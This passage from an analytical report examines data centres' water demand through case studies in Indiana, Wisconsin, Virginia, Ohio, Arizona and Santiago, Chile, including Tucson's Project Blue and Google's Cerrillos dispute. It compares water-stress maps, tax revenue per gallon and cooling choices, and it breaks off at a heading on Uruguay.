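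The plan has also brought the dispute to Indianapolis, where 21 of the 24 members of the city-county council signed a letter raising concerns about secrecy and environmental harm, according to ENR's *Indiana Advances $560M Water Supply Plan for Mega Projects Despite Objections*. Citizens expects to draw 11–13 MGD from Eagle Creek Reservoir, up from 10, and Lebanon would send treated wastewater back to the reservoir. WFYI reports that some residents also fear for the aquifers in Hamilton County. Citizens has a good answer to them, since it is expanding only its treatment of river and reservoir water. Its answer on secrecy is weaker, because it began holding regular public sessions only after committing to the project.

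### Port Washington, Wisconsin: 1.2 MGD beside a Great Lake

Port Washington, Wisconsin, is a small city on Lake Michigan with plenty of water nearby, but its utility's 2024 report showed less than 2 million gallons a day (MGD) of remaining capacity. Vantage, which is developing a data centre there for OpenAI and Oracle, asked for 1.2 MGD, more than 60% of the capacity left for all future users. Vantage is paying for upgrades that cost over $100 million.

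The purpose of the water is unclear. A local television station reported in 2025 that Vantage would use it for cooling on the hottest days, but Vantage later told the state's environmental regulator that it was for fighting fires. If so, the case provides little evidence about cooling. The utility would still have to hold the 1.2 MGD in reserve on the hottest days, because a fire could start then.

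The upgrades cost more than $80 million per MGD, twice the top of Han and colleagues' range. Han and colleagues left this project out of the 17 they used to set that range. The upgrades may also serve other purposes, but a smaller project in Leesburg cost about $50 million per MGD, which suggests that small additions are relatively expensive.

### Botetourt County, Virginia: the next 6 MGD

In Botetourt County, in western Virginia, the lasting constraint is where the water will come from. In October 2025 the Western Virginia Water Authority agreed to supply a planned Google data centre with 2 million gallons a day at first, and up to 8 million once the centre is complete. The full amount is about 30 times what the town's largest existing customer, a drinks bottler, uses. The works should cost roughly $300 million, which Google is expected to pay.

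According to the county's agreement with the authority, the later increase from 2 to 8 MGD "will limit the water supply available" to the rest of the authority's area and "will impair economic and other development opportunities" in the places that depend on it. The authority would need a new source, and the county estimates that finding one and bringing it into use can take 20 years or more. Han and colleagues write that the project has brought the authority's search forward by decades.

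This evidence is unusually good because it comes from public bodies that wanted the data centre. However, the harm depends on an expansion beyond the first 2 MGD, which may never happen, and the county's lawyers may have chosen strong words to justify charging Google for the new source. The neighbouring localities still have a reasonable complaint, because they could lose a future factory to a water shortage while Botetourt collects the data centre's property taxes.

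### Columbus, Ohio: the same water in a bigger system

Google used 405 million gallons of water at its New Albany data centre in 2024, according to company figures in Columbus Free Press' *Google's Columbus Data Center Secrets Exposed*. It used slightly more in The Dalles that year, 434 million gallons. New Albany buys its water from Columbus, whose utility serves 1.4 million people, so Google used about 0.8 gallons a day for each person served, compared with 73 gallons in The Dalles.

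A large utility also has more spare capacity on its peak day. In the 2006 survey, systems serving over 500,000 people had an average surplus of 9.4 MGD. If Google's demand in New Albany peaks at 2.2 times the average, as it does in The Dalles, the campus needs about 2.4 MGD on its peak day. An average system in that group could easily supply one such campus, but four would use up its surplus.

The Columbus area has at least 130 data centres. Willson reports that the city is expanding its treatment capacity, looking for new water sources and considering recycled wastewater, and is raising water rates by 18% and sewer rates by 8% this year. Population growth, a semiconductor factory and the prospect of worse droughts are also behind the expansion, so the 18% increase cannot be attributed to data centres alone.

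Roger Wehner of Amazon told reporters in New Albany that the company's data centres use much less water in Ohio than in warmer places, according to the Ohio House's *More Than Electricity*. That is plausible for annual use, but Microsoft's plan in Wisconsin shows that a cool climate lowers annual use more than peak use.

Smaller cities nearby have less spare water capacity. Marysville has two data centres to its south, and WYSO (2025) quotes an official there who wants to start "curtailing and limiting" their use of the city's water. Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers* lists two bills on data centres' water use that were before the state legislature in April 2026. One would make data centres pay their own water costs, and the other would make them report how much they use.

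### What the developer's money buys

Developers have paid for upgrades in most of these cases, and Microsoft also gave $25 million to secure about 0.64 MGD in Leesburg. Han and colleagues want companies to go further and add at least as much capacity as they take, a policy they call "pipe neutral". They measure it with a score:

score = (capacity the data centre adds − capacity it reserves) ÷ spare capacity the town had

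Port Washington's score would be −0.6 or lower without the upgrades, and zero if the upgrades add 1.2 MGD. A score below −1 means a town does not have enough water. The measure fails for a town like Lebanon because its spare capacity is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a meaningless number.

Payment can help cover the cost of new supply, but it cannot shorten a 20-year search for a new source by much. Lebanon will wait until 2031 for its last 8 MGD or so of new supply. Until new supply arrives, a utility that gives its remaining capacity to a data centre has less for other customers. Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000, had set aside only 0.65 MGD for all new large customers as of March 2026.

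Lebanon's new pipes will also serve other people. Meta's share is 8 of the 25 MGD, and the builders who had to wait in 2024 could get water from 2027. The capacity that Meta reserves is much less useful to its neighbours, because Meta will be using it in hot weather, when they most need extra water, and it will be available in winter, when they need it least. A utility can reduce its financial risk by charging for reserved capacity, as The Dalles' consultants proposed, so that a data centre pays for its pipes even in the months when it hardly uses them.

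### Giving up evaporation

Dry cooling avoids the summer peak in water use, and it has worked on a large scale in Northern Virginia. In 2024 the data centres served by Loudoun Water had about 4,000 MW of computing load but withdrew only 10.9 MGD on their peak day, because many use dry cooling. Han and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 20–50 MGD if all of them had used evaporative cooling. The utility had less than 30 MGD to spare in 2022, so even a system that serves more than 300,000 people might have run out of capacity.

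Cooling with less evaporation raises the electricity peak on the hottest afternoons. Han and colleagues compare the costs of supplying the extra power and the water for a site with 100 MW of computers. They assume that evaporation lowers the peak PUE by 0.15, which saves 15 MW, and then double this to 30 MW to allow for the reserve that power companies hold. Generators to supply 30 MW would cost $37 million in the South and $71 million in the Northeast. The water capacity needed for evaporation would cost $12.5–62.5 million, so they call evaporation "economically competitive".

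The result depends heavily on the doubling. Without it, the generators cost $19–35 million, and evaporation is clearly cheaper only for sites that need little water. Under the same assumptions, Meta's campus in Lebanon would need an extra 150 MW on the hottest afternoons and $186–355 million worth of generators. The water and wastewater capacity Meta has reserved is worth about $270 million, near the middle of that range.

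## Arizona: data centres in a dry region

Lebanon and Port Washington had to build more treatment plants and pipes, but in Arizona the water itself is scarce. People who object to data centres there often cite maps showing what share of data centres are in places short of water. That share ranges from a quarter to three-quarters, mostly because the mapmakers count different data centres and define a shortage differently.

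### What the maps measure

Lorenzo Rosa, an environmental scientist at the Carnegie Institution for Science, led a worldwide study published in October 2026. According to Nield (2026), in *One-Quarter of Data Centers Are Located in Water-Stressed Areas, Study Shows*, the team located 9,347 data centres and looked for months in which local demand for water exceeds supply. About 25% of the sites have at least one such month a year, and 523 (a little over 5%) have nine or more.

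Rosa and Sangiorgio (2026), in *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas*, explain that a region can get through one dry month on stored water, but a shortage of five months or more usually means drawing down rivers and groundwater. About 15% of the sites are in regions with shortages that long.

The study shows where data centres and water shortages coincide but does not measure harm. The team writes that whether this overlap produces "measurable consequences for other water users remains an open question". They suspect neighbours carry more of the risk than the data centres do, because operators can usually pay for whatever water there is.

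Most other maps show water stress, the share of a region's available water that its users already claim. On a widely used World Resources Institute scale, stress is "high" once withdrawals pass 40% of the renewable supply. A region can therefore have high stress while more than half of its supply is unclaimed, and never have a month in which demand exceeds supply. That is probably the main reason Akinade and colleagues cite a share of 43% for the world's data centres, while Rosa's team found 25%.

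Bloomberg's widely quoted figure of two-thirds is higher again because it covers only recent construction. The Water Foundation describes it as the share of new data centres since 2022 that are in areas of high water stress. For all American data centres, Bloomberg's share is about 58%, according to Phoenix New Times. In an interview, Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, stretched the two-thirds figure to cover data centres worldwide.

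*Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues, 2026) puts the share for the United States at nearly 75%, using a monthly measure under which one month of water stress is enough for a county to count. *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* (James, 2026) reports that two-thirds of planned projects are in areas of drought, which is different from water stress. Drought means that a place is drier than usual, so a wet state can be in drought while a desert is not.

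| Data centres counted | Test | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,347 worldwide | Demand exceeds supply for nine months or more | 6% | Rosa and Sangiorgio |
| 9,347 worldwide | Demand exceeds supply for at least one month | 25% | Rosa and Sangiorgio |
| Worldwide | High water stress | 43% | Akinade and colleagues |
| All in the United States | High water stress | 58% | Phoenix New Times |
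| New since 2022 | High water stress | two-thirds | Water Foundation |
| 809 planned in the United States | Drought | two-thirds | James |
| 4,147 in the United States | Elevated stress in at least one month | nearly 75% | Talukder and colleagues |

Masley objects to Bloomberg's map marking northern Virginia as highly stressed, because he found no other source that describes it that way. The best support he found was a *Financial Times* report of several dry spells and a drought in 2023. The ratio may explain the red dots, since it counts water that users withdraw and later return, so a populous region can score high without running short. He also points out that the dots show where data centres are, not how much water they use, which is true of all these maps.

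A more local measure can mislead too. Akinade and colleagues review an index that compares a data centre's withdrawals with the river flow available in a drought. A 250 MW site would take 43% of that flow at Phoenix and almost none of it at The Dalles, where the Columbia is very large. But The Dalles generally cannot draw on the Columbia, and Phoenix also uses groundwater and Colorado River water brought by canal from hundreds of miles away. A map can give residents a reason to ask about supply, but the answer depends on which water the data centre would take.

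### Maricopa County's 905 million gallons

Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, is one of the largest data centre markets in the country. Masley uses it as his test case for dry places, and by his figures data centres account for 0.12% of the county's water use.

Amber Walsh, an analyst at Bluefield Research, told Circle of Blue, a non-profit newsroom that covers water, that data centres in Arizona would consume about 905 million gallons in 2025. Masley divides this by the 777 billion gallons that Maricopa County uses in a year to estimate data centres' share of the county's water use. The 905 million gallons covers the whole state, so the county's true share would be slightly lower. The county's golf courses use 29 billion gallons, 32 times as much as the state's data centres.

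*Data centers guzzle Arizona's water and power. We calculated how much* gives a higher estimate for 2025 of 10,200 acre-feet, or 3.3 billion gallons. This figure probably includes water used by power plants, because the article says that cooling and power generation for the county's data centres together use as much water as 36,000 to 40,000 homes, and 10,200 acre-feet would supply about 37,000 homes at the rate Circle of Blue uses.

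Ceres estimated that data centres in the Phoenix area use 385 million gallons of water a year for cooling, and projected that this would rise to about 3.7 billion within six years as 124 existing and planned sites fill up. Grist suggests that the projection may be too high.

| Estimate | Gallons a year | Share of Maricopa County's use |
|---|---|---|
| Ceres, Phoenix area, current cooling | 385 million | 0.05% |
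| Bluefield, all Arizona, 2025 | 905 million | 0.12% |
| Bluefield, 2025, probably with power plants | 3.3 billion | 0.4% |
| Ceres, Phoenix area, projected cooling | 3.7 billion | 0.5% |
| Golf courses in the county | 29 billion | 3.7% |

Masley's conclusion holds in all these cases. Even in the highest, data centres would use about an eighth as much water as golf. His figure also contradicts a claim in the *New York Times* that some homebuilders around Phoenix had paused because of droughts "exacerbated by data centers". The state's groundwater rules caused the pause, and the homebuilders' complaint is about those rules. Data centres use 0.12% of the water, which is too little to have caused it.

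### Fifty times the tax per gallon

Masley's stronger argument is about tax revenue. He calculates that data centres in the county generate about 50 times as much per gallon of water as golf courses do. He argues that a desert city needs a tax base, so it should prefer the industries that generate the most tax revenue per gallon.

Figures from two industry studies reproduce the ratio. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), which the industry commissioned, credits data centres with $863 million in state and local taxes in Arizona in 2023. Dividing by 905 million gallons of water gives 95 cents a gallon. The Arizona Alliance for Golf credits golf with $518 million in 2021, and dividing by 29 billion gallons gives 1.8 cents, making the ratio 53.

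This calculation overstates golf's tax revenue per gallon, because it divides taxes from the whole state by water use in one county. Golf uses about 2% of Arizona's water, according to the Alliance, which is roughly 45 billion gallons. With that figure, golf yields 1.1 cents of tax a gallon, and the ratio of data centres' yield to golf's rises to about 83.

The data centre half has the opposite problem, because PwC counts taxes from construction, suppliers and the spending of everyone they employ, while the 905 million gallons covers only cooling water. A tax figure that broad should be compared with a water figure that includes power plants. Using 3.3 billion gallons, data centres yield 26 cents of tax a gallon, about 15 times golf's 1.8 cents. PwC's estimates also change between reports. *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) raised the 2023 tax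 figure to $916 million, and the number of people working directly in the industry in Arizona that year from 14,430 to 21,530.

Tax exemptions make the figure harder to interpret. Since 2013 Arizona has let qualifying data centres buy hardware and software free of sales tax, and Circle of Blue reports that 64 have qualified. At the state rate of 5.6%, $1 billion of servers would otherwise bring in $56 million. The state loses this money only if the company would have come without the exemption, which nobody can observe. Fortune (2026) cites the subsidy tracker Good Jobs First, which found that at least 14 states do not disclose the revenue they lose to data centres.

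A forecast for one project gives a lower figure. Beale Infrastructure, the developer of Project Blue, a campus planned near Tucson, expected it to bring the city $97 million in taxes between 2026 and 2035. The first phase would have used about 143 million gallons of water a year, so the city would have received roughly 7 cents a gallon. That excludes state, county and school taxes, but is still nearly four times what golf yields per gallon to state and local governments combined.

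Data centres therefore pay more tax per gallon of water than golf does, perhaps 50 times as much, though that estimate is loose and the true multiple could be 15 or 80. The gap with farms is wider. Water Agenda, an Arizona newsletter, calculates that agriculture uses 72% of the state's water and produces about a tenth of a cent of economic output per gallon, against 50 cents for chip factories.

Masley also estimates that replacing every golf course in Arizona with data centres that use the same amount of water would add $42 billion a year in tax revenue. The scenario is hypothetical, since no state could attract that many data centres. They would need about 45 billion gallons of cooling water, 2.6 times what all American data centres consumed on site in 2023.

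The tax a data centre pays per gallon of water also depends heavily on its cooling system. CyrusOne, a data centre company, runs eight buildings in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, that use no water for cooling and only 180,000 gallons a year for humidity. Their tax per gallon must be very high because they use so little water.

### A small share of an overdrawn supply

Groundwater supplied 54% of Maricopa County's water in 2015, according to the Water Resources Research Center (2025) at the University of Arizona. In 2023 the state's groundwater model projected that the Phoenix area's wells would fall short of demand by 4.86 million acre-feet, or about 4%, over the next hundred years.

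Comparing data centres' water use with the groundwater shortfall is more useful than comparing it with the county's total use. Spread evenly, the shortfall is 48,600 acre-feet a year. Bluefield's figure of 905 million gallons, or 2,777 acre-feet, is 0.12% of total use but would be nearly 6% of the shortfall if all of it came from wells. Some of it does not, because many data centres buy river water from cities. On the same assumption, golf's 29 billion gallons is 1.8 times the shortfall, so golf or farming would be a better place to start closing it. But most of the data centres have not been built yet, and a government can refuse a new user much more easily than it can cut off an existing one.

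In the regulated areas around Arizona's big cities, a developer who wants to subdivide land for homes must show a water supply that will last 100 years. After the 2023 projection, the state stopped approving new subdivisions that relied on local groundwater outside Buckeye, a fast-growing city west of Phoenix. Existing developments that pump groundwater have to pay to put back what they use. Neither rule applies to industry, and the homebuilders' lobby complains of unequal treatment. The freeze has since eased. Urban Renewal Atlas, an unsigned website, reports that in October 2025 the state gave the utility EPCOR a new kind of approval that let building resume there, with customers paying the extra cost. It also reports that data centres kept the water they already had.

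Developers had planned a community of more than 9,700 homes called Cipriani on 2,069 acres in Buckeye. In August 2024 they sold the land to Tract, a company that prepares sites for data centres and expects to fit up to 40 there. Circle of Blue reports that Tract intends to drill its own wells, and that a city planning document limits the company to 2,000 acre-feet of groundwater a year.

That limit is about 0.08% of the county's water use, and it is also 72% of what Bluefield estimates all of Arizona's data centres consumed in 2025. Both are correct. Neither settles whether Buckeye's aquifer will be worse off, which depends on what would have happened to the land otherwise:

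- If the homes had gone ahead, they would have needed about 3,200 acre-feet a year, at the state's rule of thumb of three homes to an acre-foot. The data centres would then save water.
- If the state had kept the homes from using groundwater, the land might have stayed empty, and the data centres would add up to 2,000 acre-feet of pumping.
- If the land had been under irrigated cotton or alfalfa, the data centres would use much less water per acre than the crop.

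The homes would also return far more of their water to the sewers, and the city could treat and reuse it.

### Does a new user replace an old one?

Masley expects data centres to compete with industries that use water less efficiently, "hopefully pricing out" some of them. His argument depends on this. Data centres' high tax yield per gallon is a reason to give them water that golf courses or farms now use, but if those users carry on as before, total water use rises.

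Around Phoenix, farms in the regulated area used more water than cities until 1990. By 2019 cities used half the water and farms 30%, largely because suburbs had spread over irrigated land. Data centres built on farmland could also replace farm water use. A data centre with its own well on open desert would not replace any existing use, because no rule requires other users, such as golf courses, to pump less when a new one starts.

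In Chandler, Active Infrastructure proposed to replace a vacant building with a data centre. Its lawyer said the city would get back the roughly 12 million gallons of water a year used by the old building's cooling system, which the owner had to keep running for insurance purposes. Phoenix New Times found that the development agreement would have allowed the data centre to use much more water than the company said it expected to use. It is also doubtful that the data centre should get credit for the saving, since any arrangement that let the owner switch off the old cooling system would have saved the same water.

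Cities have begun to set their own limits on water use. Since 2015 Chandler has allowed data centres 115 gallons a day for each thousand square feet, so a building of 250,000 square feet may use about 10.5 million gallons a year and must get any more from another source. Buckeye's cap is equivalent to about 89 gallons a day for each thousand square feet. Marana, a town northwest of Tucson, decided in December 2024 not to supply data centres with potable water. According to Aquafornia's *Arizona cities are taking different approaches to regulate large water users* (2025), such rules can also apply to golf courses and some factories.

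### Project Blue

The Tucson dispute began over a 290-acre site near the Pima County fairgrounds, on the southeastern edge of the city. In June 2025 the county's Board of Supervisors agreed to rezone the land and sell it to Beale Infrastructure for a data centre that officials knew as Project Blue. Beale then asked Tucson to annex the site, which would have made the data centre a customer of the city's water utility.

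The city projected that the first four buildings would use about 440 acre-feet of water a year, and all ten about 870 acre-feet, or 283 million gallons, according to Government Technology. The city manager, Tim Thomure, compared this with the water use of two golf courses. Smith (2025), in *Tucson deal*, calculated from city documents that a second site would have brought the total above that of four golf courses. By the rule of thumb that an acre-foot supplies three homes for a year, the first site would have used as much water as about 2,600 homes.

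Beale offered to cool the buildings with reclaimed water (treated wastewater). The City of Tucson's fact sheet *Project Blue* (2025) said the company would design, build and pay for the extra pipes, and would make the project "water positive" by funding other schemes to replace all the water it consumed. At a public meeting on 4 August 2025, Beale Infrastructure (2025) said it would invest more than $100 million, including in about 18 miles of new pipe. Together, the two sites would take 6% of the utility's reclaimed water.

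This offer was better than most in the cases described so far, because it would not have drawn on drinking water and would have given that side of the city a new supply. But a desert city has other uses for reclaimed water, such as watering parks or letting it soak into the ground to refill the aquifer. The offer's value therefore depended on the replacement schemes, and on whether they would return water to Tucson's own aquifer.

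Many residents opposed the plan, over electricity as well as water. Days after the meeting, the mayor and council unanimously rejected the annexation. On 8 August, Beale Infrastructure (2025) announced it was cancelling the reclaimed-water expansion.

Beale Infrastructure continued the project without the city, under Pima County's rules, and announced that it had redesigned the project for closed-loop dry cooling. On 3 December 2025 the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025), which regulates utilities, voted four to one to approve the project's power supply agreement with Tucson Electric Power. AZBEX, a construction newsletter, reports that Beale then signed an agreement with the county to spend $15 million in the community, match all its electricity use with renewable energy, and use water only for general operations such as fire suppression. Site work had begun by April 2026, according to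 *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10* (Schutte, 2026).

Opponents failed to stop the data centre but won most of what they had asked for on water. The golf-course comparison was accurate but did not persuade them, perhaps because many Tucsonans would also have opposed two new golf courses. Tucson, however, lost the $100 million of reclaimed-water works and probably most of the $97 million in city taxes, because the site remains outside city limits.

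The net water saving is also smaller, because generating the extra electricity for dry cooling consumes water. If the site drew its maximum of 350 MW all year and dry cooling added 10% to its electricity use, power plants would have to generate an extra 307 million kWh. Talukder and colleagues give a US average of up to 1.8 litres per kWh for power plants, excluding hydropower. At that rate, the extra electricity would consume about 450 acre-feet of water, roughly half of the 870 that the new design saves. Solar panels would consume almost none, while plants that consume 3.5 litres per kWh would cancel nearly the whole saving. Talukder and colleagues conclude that dry cooling is worthwhile mainly in very dry regions, and only where it adds little to the electricity bill. Tucson is very dry, but its hot summers make it harder to keep the added electricity cost low.

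Beale is planning a second campus of about 600 acres in Marana, where the ban on potable water already applies. Opponents there tried to put the rezoning to a public vote, according to Axios' *Arizona one of the top states for data centers* (2026). The head of the state's chamber of commerce told Axios that data centre development in Arizona was slowing, and cited local opposition as a main reason, along with longer deliberation over energy.

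## Santiago, Chile: a wrong number and a real dispute

Cerrillos is a municipality of about 88,000 people in south-west Santiago. In 2019 Google applied to build a $200 million data centre there and cool it with groundwater. Residents had been fighting the plan for years when Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* made it famous in 2025, with a comparison that was about 1,000 times too large. Hao has since corrected it. The residents' legal case, which reached the courts in 2020, did not use the comparison.

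### Litres and cubic metres

Hao wrote that the data centre could use more than 1,000 times as much water as everyone living in Cerrillos. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025) reprints the calculation from Hao's endnotes. Google's environmental filing gave a figure of 169 litres per second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. The municipal water service, SMAPA, appeared to say that homes in Cerrillos used 5,097,946 litres in 2019. Dividing the first annual total by the second gives 1,045.

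Masley tested the second number by dividing it by the population. The result was about 0.16 litres per resident per day, less than a glass of water, for drinking, cooking and washing. He suspected that SMAPA had counted in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). In that case, homes would have used 5.1 billion litres, or about 159 litres per person per day, which is ordinary for a city, and the ratio would fall from 1,045 to 1.045.

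Hao had suspected the same thing before publication. She told Masley that the figures came from SMAPA's answer to a freedom of information request, and that her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, had asked SMAPA whether they were really in cubic metres but got no reply. Other Chilean journalists and organisations vouched for the number, so she used it. The request had asked for litres, but Masley pointed out that the table in the reply had no units. He also noticed that Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of the water that SMAPA supplies, which makes sense only if the figure is in cubic metres.

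In December 2025 Hao (2025) published a correction, took full responsibility and thanked Masley. The book now states that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos" over a year. She also corrected the book's forecast of AI's water use worldwide, which had presented withdrawals as consumption.

The original comparison had been in print for about six months by then, and Hao had repeated it in an interview. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI wants our water* makes a similar comparison, giving the data centre's use as 7.6 million litres a day, roughly what the community uses in a year. Google's maximum was 14.6 million litres a day. The lower figure equals 2 million gallons, the amount Google planned to use in Uruguay, so the foundation may have mixed up the two projects. Homes in Cerrillos use about 14 million litres a day, so 7.6 million would be about half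 a day's supply.

People on the other side have exaggerated the error as well. The introduction to a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) says that Hao's bestselling book overestimated "AI's water use by one thousand times". The thousandfold error concerned one proposed building, while her figure for AI worldwide was about ten times too high as a measure of consumption.

### How much would it have used?

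Masley thinks even the corrected sentence is misleading, because 169 litres per second was the most Google could draw, and companies ask for enough water to cover the worst case. He estimates that the data centre would have used about 20% of the maximum. He bases this on The Dalles, where he says Google had the same maximum and consumed 275 million gallons in 2021.

This is a weak basis for the estimate. By the maximum, Masley probably means the 3.88 MGD of groundwater rights from the old smelter site in The Dalles, which did not limit how much water Google could buy from the city. Google's use there has also grown, reaching 39% of that maximum in 2025. Masley adds that Cerrillos is cooler, averaging 71°F in its hottest month against 88°F in The Dalles, but he seems to be comparing a day-and-night average with an afternoon high. Summer afternoons are about equally hot in the two places.

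Google already runs a data centre in Quilicura, on the northern edge of Santiago. It consumed 461 million litres of water in 2024, according to a company document cited in GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*. That is about 9% of the Cerrillos maximum, which supports Masley's argument, although the two sites may differ in size. But the Google data centre that consumed the most water in 2024, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day, according to WIRED (2025). That is 70% of the Cerrillos maximum, so a large site can come fairly close to it.

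The table compares these possibilities with the water used by homes in Cerrillos and with the 54.1 billion litres that SMAPA supplied to about 650,000 people in 2019.

| Assumed use by the data centre | Billion litres a year | Compared with homes in Cerrillos | Compared with SMAPA's whole supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum, 169 litres per second, all year | 5.33 | 105% | 9.8% |
| As much as Google bought in The Dalles in 2025 | 2.08 | 41% | 3.8% |
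| Masley's estimate, 1 MGD | 1.38 | 27% | 2.6% |
| As much as Google consumed in Quilicura in 2024 | 0.46 | 9% | 0.9% |

Masley himself gives 3% for his estimate because he converts 1 MGD to 1.77 billion litres a year instead of 1.38 billion.

Hao keeps the maximum because researchers don't agree on how much to discount it, and because companies can ask for more water once they have built. In Aragon, in north-eastern Spain, Amazon applied to raise the authorised water consumption of its three existing data centres by 48%, citing hotter weather. Hao's wording is accurate, because the data centre "could" have used that much, but many readers will take it as a forecast. Masley's range is a better forecast, but the maximum is the right number for deciding whether to grant permission, and Google's own engineers used it when they modelled the effect on the groundwater.

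### Three wells in an aquifer closed to new users

All the comparisons in the table are flawed because the data centre would not have taken its water from SMAPA. Hao wrote that it would draw on the public water source, and Masley calculated how much it would add to demand on the municipal system. But according to the judgment of the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court in Santiago that heard the case, Google would have pumped untreated groundwater from three wells on its own site, using rights that it had acquired from earlier holders and transferred there.

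The wells would have tapped the Santiago Central aquifer, which supplies a large part of the city's population, according to *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026). Chile's water authority, the Dirección General de Aguas (DGA), had restricted new pumping there in 2005 because rain and rivers were not refilling the aquifer fast enough. By mid-2010 it had granted rights to more water than users could sustainably pump. In November 2019, with central Chile almost ten years into a drought, the DGA prohibited new rights. Google's rights were older, so the ban did not affect them.

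Google's planned water use should therefore be compared with what the aquifer could spare, and by the DGA's own account the aquifer was already overdrawn. Google would have made the shortage worse only if the previous owners of its water rights had been pumping less than the full amount. Otherwise, its pumping would have replaced theirs. Arizona's cities also have to consider previous water use when a data centre buys land that farmers may or may not have irrigated.

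The DGA reversed its position on this within a week. On 31 January 2020 it told the environmental regulator, the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (SEA), that Google had not shown that a full impact study was unnecessary. Google's model predicted that the water level would fall by 60 centimetres, and the DGA would not rule out significant harm. The SEA asked it to clarify. On 7 February the DGA replied that the previous owners had paid no fees for leaving their rights unused since 2007, so they had presumably been pumping already. It concluded that the data centre's effects would therefore be "non-existent".

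The inference is reasonable, since Chile charges owners who do not use their water. But it is indirect, and the DGA conceded that it would need field measurements from before the transfer to confirm it. In the same letter, it called Google's groundwater information deficient and said it expected the pumping to lower the water level in other people's wells. It asked for monthly monitoring, with corrective measures if the level fell further than modelled. The SEA approved the project on 24 February.

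MOSACAT, a local water campaign group, found the figure of 169 litres per second by reading all 347 pages of Google's filing. In August 2019 residents asked for a formal public consultation, but the SEA refused because they had applied too late. In April 2020 a group asked the SEA to annul the approval. The SEA refused, and the group and the municipality went to court. Their main demand on water was a full environmental impact study instead of the shorter declaration Google had submitted. They also complained about air pollution, traffic and archaeological remains.

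### One resident left in court

The case was due for a hearing in December 2021, but the parties asked to postpone it for 90 days. In February 2022, during that pause, Google told the SEA that it wanted to replace the cooling towers with air-cooled chillers, which would end its use of the three wells. The SEA replied in June that this change did not need an environmental assessment. The municipality then withdrew from the case because the data centre would no longer use groundwater, and all the other claimants except Claudia Fuentes Lizama also withdrew.

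Google proposed the switch to air cooling two years before the court ruled, according to the judgment, although news reports, including Belaich's, often describe it as a response to losing the case. The residents can still claim much of the credit, because Google made the proposal while their lawsuit was pending, and it led most of them to drop the suit. Google could have had other reasons, such as the falling cost of air cooling, but the timing makes the lawsuit the most likely cause.

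Google argued that the complaint about water was now moot. The court disagreed, because the SEA's 2022 reply had not altered the original approval, which still allowed cooling towers. The SEA had also argued that the rules did not require it to consider climate change when assessing the aquifer. The court accepted that no law expressly required this, but held that such a vulnerable aquifer called for an assessment under the worst plausible conditions, including a long drought. It also found that the DGA had contradicted itself and relied on hypothetical language.

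On 26 February 2024 the court annulled part of the approval and suspended the rest until the SEA had reassessed the effect on the aquifer, taking any change of cooling system into account. The court found that the authorities had not properly ruled out harm to the aquifer, but it did not find that the data centre would cause harm. Google replied that it had already submitted a change to air cooling, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chile partially reverses Google data center permit over water use concerns*. In September 2024 the company gave up the 2020 approval and said that "a new process will start from scratch" (PBS, *Google to pause plans for big data center in Chile*).

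If Google had used only 9% of its maximum, the court's reasoning would still apply. A smaller draw would have made significant harm less likely, and a study might well have cleared the project. But the project would still have needed a study of the aquifer, which figures for the number of homes in Cerrillos or the size of SMAPA's supply could not replace.

### Air cooling without an environmental assessment

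Google has since proposed an air-cooled design for Cerrillos, but residents still oppose it, partly because the project will have no environmental assessment. According to Roa Núñez (2026), in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*, Gabriel Boric's government changed the rules on which projects need one, raising the threshold for stored fuel to 1,000 tonnes and relaxing the requirement for power lines. Civil society groups argue that the changes were tailored to data centres and have asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile.

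BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026) reported the regulator's decision on 19 October. The site will have 44 diesel engines, but the SEA decided that Google did not need an environmental assessment because they are only for backup, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026). In November another mayor in the Santiago area, Matías Toledo of Puente Alto, asked whether a data centre planned there would be assessed and said he did not want a repeat of Cerrillos (CNN Chile, *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos*, 2026).

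MOSACAT and the environmental organisation OLCA presented their current objections to a committee of the regional council that month. El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) lists noise, heat, electricity use and the danger of diesel leaking into the aquifer. MOSACAT wants the regional government to pay for an independent study.

Some of these objections follow from the switch to air cooling. The extra fan power can make air-cooled equipment noisier, and all the heat leaves as warm air instead of partly as vapour. How far that heat would reach into the neighbourhood is uncertain. The diesel objection concerns groundwater quality, so pumping less water does not address it. The groups also still object to the amount of water used, but their case is much weaker than in 2020 because an air-cooled site would use little water on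 site.

The rest of the industry in Chile has moved the same way. Natalia López, who runs its trade association, told *El Mercurio*, in the article that GDA republished, that no data centre installed in the past five years uses water "permanently". That wording could still allow evaporative cooling on hot days, and the claim comes from the industry. But Antonia Berríos, a water lawyer at the environmental organisation FIMA, sees the same trend in projects that have gone through assessment, and credits the communities that raised the alarm. If fewer data centres have to file assessments, she and MOSACAT will find the trend harder to check. Without Google's filing, nobody outside the company and the authorities would have known about the 169 litres per second.

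This explains why correcting the book did not end the dispute. In an interview with Rüsberg (2026), *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*, MOSACAT blames the authorities as much as Google. That may be too harsh, given that a Chilean court ruled for the last claimant, but the complaint is about who checks the company's figures.

### Uruguay: 2 million gallons a day

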